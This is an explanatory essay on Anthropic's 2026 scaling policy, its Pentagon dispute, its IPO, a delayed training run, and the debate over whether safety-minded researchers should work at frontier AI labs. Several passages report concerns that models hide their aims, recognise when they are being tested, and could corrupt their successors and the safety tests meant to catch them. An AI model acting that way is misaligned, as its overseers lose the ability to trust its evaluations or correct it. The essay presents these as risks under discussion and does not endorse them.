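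Doubling the speed of progress squares the yearly gain rather than doubling it. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much compute and get three times as much out of each unit, for a ninefold gain. At twice the speed, they would make two ninefold gains in one year, which multiply to 81. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI tools merely keep progress steady while other sources of improvement run out.

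In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met it, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with a document dated 9 November, in which Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold on its own. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model, while the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

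Under the current policy, meeting the threshold triggers security work, monitoring of all AI development activity, tests of the models' behaviour and an externally reviewed report, but not a pause. In 2025, when the general promise was still in force, Anthropic's policy had a similar threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which would have required the company to put safeguards in place before continuing.

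### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case of the company losing money and favour over a principle. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic already did defence work but refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei said that the first was incompatible with democratic values and that AI was not yet reliable enough for the second.

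President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it for its speech, but that a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

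The contract in dispute was worth up to $200 million, which became a small sum for Anthropic as it grew. Rijo reports that the company had $17.0 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which works out to $200 million in little more than a day. The designation could do more damage than the loss of the contract. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ended, and that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

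The refusal probably also had some commercial benefits. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because of its principles, and losing them would have hurt the company more than losing one contract. Still, its managers could not have known in February how the courts, the government or customers would react, and they held their position for months after the penalties began.

This dispute was probably not connected to the weaker scaling policy, although some critics linked them because Anthropic published the policy in the same month. The scaling policy deals with catastrophic risks from advanced models, and changing it did not allow either of the uses the Pentagon wanted. Anthropic had also set at least one of the new policy's safety goals by 19 February, five days before the policy took effect, so the policy was not an overnight response to the dispute.

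### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic states its duties as a public benefit corporation on the cover of its prospectus, which warns investors that it may choose to earn them less. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used Twitter's sale to Elon Musk to show why this status matters. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong owner, but his offer was so high that their duty to shareholders obliged them to accept it. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

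Even so, experts cited by ABC News say Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, and critics later accused it of abandoning the motto. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing understates the company's "willingness to pay real costs for safety", presumably because Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company.

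Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing's long list of risks covers harm to shareholders and largely ignores harm to everyone else. He says the filing mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of skills that can follow. He wants the company to publish a second statement covering risks to the public. That would suit a company with Anthropic's legal purpose, though the filing's focus on shareholders is unsurprising because a prospectus exists to inform investors.

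The filing is plainer about Anthropic's research plans. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic used the phrase "closing the loop" for a future in which Claude could continuously improve later versions of itself, and said this might increase the risk of losing control of AI. That month it also called on AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). By October, as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, closing the loop was the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do this.

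Anthropic also told investors that its models already write much of its code and increasingly do its research, "including our safety research". It warned that a model with hidden aims could therefore corrupt both its successors and the tests meant to catch it. The company added that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, so it might become less able to measure how safe they are.

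In a September essay calling for slower AI progress, Amodei had warned that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom". He also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed about the incentives but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

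The prospectus partly supports his suspicion. Mowshowitz concludes from it that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others did, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The scaling policy follows the same reasoning. This position is also consistent with Amodei's proposal for a legal speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, since a company can ask for a rule that binds everyone while doing what current rules allow. But it means Anthropic is, for now, racing to build a kind of AI that its chief executive wants the law to restrict.

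### A delay that raised the share price

On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic went further than the prospectus had suggested. Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. The company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety and security work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) also reports that the company had held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

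Anthropic made this delay unilaterally, and a competitor could use the six weeks to catch up. But Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, which Amodei said would make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to speed up its research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors may have thought that a short delay would prevent a costly accident, or that Anthropic could afford it. The rise is mildly encouraging for anyone who feared that shareholders wouldn't tolerate any caution, though it is little evidence of how they would react to a delay of a year.

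Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption with AI, and on 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A company with such a model has good reason to guard it better, whatever its competitors do. Safety researchers whom Anthropic had once counted as allies were also publicly attacking it.

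Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It has also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

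## Should people who fear advanced AI work for the companies building it?

Many people joined Anthropic hoping to influence decisions like the one it made to delay a training run for safety work. Others who fear AI just as much think those people should have stayed away, because good staff help a company build dangerous models sooner. The two groups disagree about how much one company or one person changes the pace of AI, and about whether safety-minded employees can win an argument that would cost their employer a lot of money.

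### Reasons to join

Sam Altman proposed OpenAI in 2015 on the grounds that someone would build advanced AI anyway. People who take jobs at AI companies now often reason the same way. The argument assumes that other developers would build it about as fast without them, and would take less care. The assumption about speed is more plausible for a new employee than for a founder, since a company with thousands of staff hardly slows down when one applicant turns down a job. It is also more plausible in 2026, with several rich companies competing, than it was in 2015. But even if advanced AI is certain to arrive some day, a few extra years could be very valuable to people trying to make it safe.

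Another argument is that safety research needs frontier models. This depends on whether findings from weaker or openly available models carry over to the strongest ones. They may not when researchers are studying models' ability to tell that they are being tested, because a weaker model may lack that ability. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that this ability had been science fiction and was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". But researchers could have access to frontier models without working for the companies. Apollo Research has called for outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, which could let them do some of the same work.

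Anthropic's favourite argument is that a careful competitor raises standards for everyone. This works only if rivals copy burdensome precautions. The best evidence for the argument is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. The British government asked leading AI companies for similar policies before its AI Safety Summit that November, and OpenAI and DeepMind later published their own. Critics reply that these policies were voluntary and gave governments an excuse to put off binding rules.

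Anthropic's lobbying is some evidence for the critics' view. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest models to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms. Anthropic opposed letting the state enforce the rules before any harm had happened, and wanted to hold developers liable afterwards. It argued that nobody yet knew the best practices well enough to write them into law. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic gave it lukewarm support, but the governor vetoed it.

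The last argument is that insiders can influence decisions, but this is true only if managers listen to them even when doing so hurts the company. The charity 80,000 Hours no longer considers the chance to change a company's culture a big reason to join. Technical details are easier to influence. Someone who designs a model's safety tests affects the result directly, without having to persuade the chief executive.

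### Carlsmith's decision

Carlsmith had this second kind of influence in mind when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. His new job was to help write the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. In his essay about the move, he admits that the job may matter less than it seems, because better instructions won't help much if the main danger comes from models that disobey them. But he argues that a model could also do great harm by faithfully following bad instructions, like the magic that gave King Midas exactly what he asked for. He also expects such documents to matter in ways nobody has foreseen.

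He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. A frontier company can, for example, demonstrate alarming behaviour in its newest models or support regulation with the authority of an industry leader, which outsiders can't do as well. He thinks these advantages outweigh what Anthropic adds to the race, and he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he notes that this thought experiment should also consider what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, since hundreds of them might be working for governments, nonprofits or more careless companies.

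Carlsmith doesn't think his decision depends on whether Anthropic is good overall. People who join an organisation generally strengthen whatever it already does, so joining a harmful one usually does harm, but a particular job can be an exception. He believes some people do good safety work at companies he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be harmful.

He then agrees with most of what a critic might say about the company he was joining. He puts the chance that the technology destroys humanity's whole future at 10 percent or more. He thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important role in such a disaster, and that no private company should be able to impose that risk on everyone alive. In his view, nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky, or to have weaker AI systems solve the problem in time, even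 though people may struggle to check their work.

Carlsmith also thinks the benefits of superintelligence, such as better medicine, don't currently justify the risk of building it. The only justification he accepts is that someone else may build it first. His defence of Anthropic's existence therefore relies heavily on the same claim Altman made in 2015.

The problem is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by racing but all would be safer if they all stopped. Some philosophers think each player should follow the rule they want everyone to follow, which here means not building. Carlsmith replies that this makes sense only when the other players reason in a similar way, and that some AI developers plan to keep building whatever anyone else does. If so, Anthropic's withdrawal wouldn't stop them. It might still help persuade governments or the public, but that is a different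 reason for stopping.

One reader said the essay fully justified not working at Anthropic, though Carlsmith had concluded the opposite. Another replied that Carlsmith gave the objections less weight, since a long list of objections isn't necessarily decisive, and most readers who voted on the exchange disagreed with the critic. But the critic also suggested that Carlsmith could have used his reputation and writing to campaign for an international treaty restraining all the companies, an alternative the essay hardly discusses. Carlsmith does argue that safety research is needed too, since a pause mainly buys time for it, and that companies can themselves support restraint. He also says that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do better work elsewhere, but he chose not to explain that part of his thinking, so readers can't check the comparison that probably mattered most.

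### Reasons to stay away

The simplest objection is that talent and money speed up the race. It applies most directly to people like Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of data. It can also apply to safety researchers. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Jan Leike were among the researchers who published early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. That work was a safety project, but it later made chatbots pleasant enough to sell.

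A defender of frontier work replied that if everyone worried about AI refuses such jobs, people who worry less will take them. He thought this would do more harm than the small delay would do good, and asked how long a delay would make the refusals worthwhile. The answer depends on whether researchers' caution affects what a company builds. If managers and competition decide everything, it hardly matters who does the research, and refusing could achieve only a delay.

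Investors face a similar choice. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, says his policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He says Anthropic's founders could easily have raised the same amount elsewhere, perhaps at a better valuation, but didn't want venture capitalists' profit motive to play a big part. Tallinn is well placed to know this, but he also has an interest in believing it.

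Tallinn gives more weight to the objection that safety-minded people lend a company credibility. He hesitated because he might seem to approve of Anthropic's plans, and he discussed this with Eliezer Yudkowsky before investing. He concedes that his name may have helped the company recruit. Wei Dai, a computer scientist well known among the rationalists, turned down the chance to invest, partly to avoid signalling approval and partly because he feared becoming biased in Anthropic's favour.

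An employee can reduce this problem by publishing disagreements with the company, as Carlsmith did. He wrote that he worried more than the typical Anthropic leader or employee about losing control of AI, and that he might have pushed harder for regulation. But few recruits write thousands of words about their doubts, and most people who hear that a safety researcher has joined Anthropic will never read what the researcher wrote.

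Jobs can also change what people believe. Carlsmith worries about working in an echo chamber and about owning shares that would lose value if he pushed for something costly. He planned to live so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares fall, but he admits some risk remains. One reader of his essay on LessWrong asked why he was taking shares at all. Someone who evaluates Claude's character may one day have to report that a model is unsafe, and the reader thought that person shouldn't stand to lose a huge sum by saying so. This seems right, and a company could easily pay people in such jobs entirely in cash.

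Carlsmith also negotiated his freedom to write. He needs Anthropic's approval for public writing about his own work there, but can publish other views on AI if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. Anthropic used to have secret agreements that barred former employees from criticising it. Carlsmith calls these bad, and says the company has stopped using them and no longer enforces the old ones.

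Another employee, who joined Anthropic in 2021, wrote down in advance what would make them quit. The list included a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy and the abolition of the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. The employee also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay. Setting such terms in advance is a sensible way to guard against gradual changes of mind. But after Anthropic dropped the policy's central promise in February 2026, a critic asked what could count as a violation if that didn't. Anthropic had followed its own amendment procedure, and a personal limit tied to a company's rules gives little protection if the company can change them.

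The remaining objection is that managers overrule insiders when it matters. OpenAI's Superalignment team never got the chips it expected, and two directors who took oversight seriously lost their seats within a week of dismissing Altman. An EA Forum essay goes further, arguing that investors and compute suppliers have so much power over AI companies that only profit maximisers can stay at the frontier. That is too strong, since Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and later delayed a training run. Neither decision did the company more harm than it could bear, though. Carlsmith himself distrusts any hope that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple the company. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race even if its competitors don't, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

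### The "moderate accelerationist" charge

In 2025 a critic on LessWrong made a much harsher case against Anthropic's leading researchers, calling them "moderate accelerationists". The critic meant that their choices had sped up AI's arrival, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, while they gave safety as the reason. The critic didn't mean that they wanted AI to arrive as soon as possible.

The critic relies mainly on what Anthropic's founders did before they started the company. Dario Amodei helped lead the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. Four of the seven co-founders (Amodei, Brown, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish) co-wrote the January 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed every laboratory that larger models would predictably perform better. By the critic's count, OpenAI increased its models' training data a hundredfold, their parameters a thousandfold and their training compute ten-thousandfold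 in three years. The critic argues that someone who wanted more time for safety research would not have published the scaling results.

One justification the researchers and their allies gave at the time was that others would soon have scaled up language models anyway. The critic doubts this, because Google had invented the transformer, the design underlying these models, but had been slow to exploit it. Another justification was that a careful group in the lead could make its models safe before releasing them. That plan failed when OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a commercial product sooner than Amodei wanted.

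They also warned of a "hardware overhang". If developers stop scaling while chips keep getting cheaper, whoever resumes can make a huge leap at once, giving society less time to adjust than it would have with steady progress. The concern is real, but the critic points out that any company in a hurry could make the same argument. Altman made it too, then sought enormous investment in new chip factories, which would supply the hardware for larger leaps.

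Commenters corrected several details:

- Sam Bankman-Fried joined Anthropic's second funding round, not its first.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust had four trustees at the time, more than the critic had implied.
- 80,000 Hours mostly restricted its Anthropic listings to jobs with some connection to safety.
- Anthropic's staff had talked to senators about a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the critic had thought the company was slow to oppose.

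These corrections make Anthropic look somewhat better but hardly affect the charge about scaling. The employee who had written down reasons to quit rejected the whole essay as one-sided. This employee thought Anthropic had produced important safety research, and considered Karen Hao, whose book supplied much of the critic's history, unreliable about the company. If Hao is unreliable, that would weaken the account of who wanted what inside OpenAI, but anyone can still check who wrote the papers. Carlsmith also accepts that Anthropic's researchers played a meaningful part in speeding up AI, and cites Amodei's work on the early GPT models.

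The critic's weakest claim is that no later good could make up for the lost time. This assumes that the lost time was long and that nothing useful came from having safety-minded people at the forefront of AI development. The critic concedes that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI with its releases, but still considers it reckless.

### Did these communities speed AI up?

The scaling research is the best evidence that people worried about AI risk sped up AI development. They helped to show that larger language models worked, and published the results. According to Hao, Google's executives resisted a large increase in spending on such models even after GPT-3, and Chinese companies wouldn't have led the way either. But Google and Microsoft had both trained language models with more than ten billion parameters before GPT-3 appeared. Somebody would probably have kept building larger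 ones, though it is much harder to say whether that would have taken one year longer or five.

The founding of rival companies is further evidence. OpenAI was founded out of fear of DeepMind, and Anthropic out of distrust of OpenAI. Each new company raised researchers' pay by competing for them, and gave investors another chance to enter the field. But investors might have funded other founders if these had stayed away, as Tallinn believes. EleutherAI's dataset and training software also helped advance the field, although its own models were always well behind the best.

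The timing of releases is the hardest evidence to interpret, because nobody can know what OpenAI would have done in 2022 if Anthropic hadn't existed. By itself, Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude that year slowed things down. But if Anthropic was one of the rivals that OpenAI's executives feared, its existence may have hastened the release of ChatGPT, which in turn alarmed Google into speeding up.

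One participant in the argument over Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI guessed that people with effective altruist or longtermist motives who worked at OpenAI had brought advanced AI forward by between six months and three years. The same person thought the grant was probably a very good one, and said that others they talked to would guess a smaller effect. The critic on LessWrong guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought something like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Both guesses are informed, but neither comes with a calculation others could check.

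Even if we knew exactly how much preparation time was lost, we couldn't say whether the loss was worth it, because nobody has measured how much a year of preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe or how much safety-minded people at the companies have lowered it. Suppose each extra year would lower the risk by one percentage point. Losing six months would then add half a point, and losing three years would add three. To make up for this, the safety-minded people would have to have lowered the risk by at least as much.

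An argument between two people about the grant showed how fragile such judgements are. One said it would be an amazingly good trade to make the race 0.001% faster if OpenAI became 5% more focused on alignment. The other thought a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than the extra focus would do good, but admitted that a decent counterargument could change their mind. Some people think it was better for GPT-3 and GPT-4 to come early than late, because they alerted the public and governments while AI was still fairly weak. So it is uncertain whether an earlier start was bad and, if it was, how bad.

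The two communities probably did speed AI up, mainly through the scaling work at OpenAI and the companies they helped to start. But that doesn't settle whether a researcher should take a job at an AI company now. One more hire at a company that already builds large models probably won't change history the way persuading the industry to build them in 2020 may have.

### The break of 2026

Coxon decided such a job was still wrong. He was 27 and had left OpenAI for Anthropic in search of a more cautious approach, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives': AI researcher leaves Anthropic* (2026). On 8 September 2026 he announced he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, in a post that drew more than 115 million views within about a day.

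Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that the researcher didn't call the companies' safety work fake, but thought it inadequate to the pressure they were under. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

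He had limited personal evidence about Anthropic, having worked there for only four months. He told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he predicted that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped staff justify pushing ahead. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had no financial reason to exaggerate the company's powers, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

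Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, replied the next day that Coxon was right about what the staff believed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He thought the company was doing what it could, but admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one. A year earlier, Carlsmith had named Hubinger as someone whose work at Anthropic seemed clearly worthwhile. Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, though they had seen the same kind of evidence and broadly agreed about the risk. Stanciuc calls this a trap rather than hypocrisy, since nobody inside believes that stopping alone would help.

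By then, making everyone stop had some political support. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’: AI researcher quits Anthropic* (2026) mentions both industry leaders' calls for a coordinated slowdown and a legislative effort to suspend AI development until federal oversight existed. If such efforts have a real chance, the argument that someone will build advanced AI anyway weakens, and campaigning outside the companies becomes more attractive.

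Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, then asked other researchers to follow Coxon. His open letter of 8 October, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026), addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. In September, he had complained in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that AI companies admit their products could be catastrophic but offer no convincing technical solutions.

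He grants that staff at the companies have far more information and resources than the public, and says he doesn't judge those who stay. But he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that America must beat China, and each company's claim that it must beat the others because only it would behave morally. In his view, none of the companies and neither country is prepared to build AI safely.

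Bengio's most persuasive evidence is his own account of playing down his colleagues' warnings for years, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue the work he loved. He also quotes Coxon, who told Time magazine about an atmosphere of "almost resignation", in which people accept the race and try to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

Bengio has an interest of his own, because the letter is also a recruitment notice for LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded, which is trying to build AI that won't scheme and will respect people's safety instructions. He reported that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. Safety researchers can now work there instead of at a frontier company, an option many lacked a few years ago. But critics of his approach doubt it would work as well in practice as he hopes, and fear it could arrive too late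 because frontier models are improving so fast and cost so much to match. If they are right, researchers who leave a frontier company for LawZero would give up influence over the models that matter most.

Criticism of Anthropic grew before its listing. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that the company was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Anthropic had long counted that community among its closest allies, so his remark was also a warning against trusting the company because of those ties. Adler says many researchers he knows consider Anthropic especially dangerous. They needn't think it is the most careless company, because the first developer to build AI that improves itself could be the most dangerous even if it takes more care than its rivals.

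Protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day of the listing demanded a ban on AI that autonomously builds more powerful AI, and Coxon spoke to the crowd. Digital Journal's *'We don’t want to die': protesters slam Claude creator Anthropic after IPO* (2026) describes the protesters standing in the rain, and KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports four arrests.

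A separate protest outside the Nasdaq in New York had different aims. Hendrix (2026), in *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say*, lists climate, socialist and community groups among the organisers and reports signs such as "Stop Tech Oligarchs" alongside "Freeze AI". Only the San Francisco protest was clearly part of the dispute among people who fear that AI could kill everyone.

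Anthropic told Nolan that it had tried to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". This answers people who think Anthropic is careless, but not the protesters in San Francisco, who wanted nobody to build self-improving AI, however carefully. Some of Anthropic's staff partly agree with the protesters. Carlsmith had written a year earlier that a wiser world would not allow any company, Anthropic included, to try to build superintelligence given what people know now.
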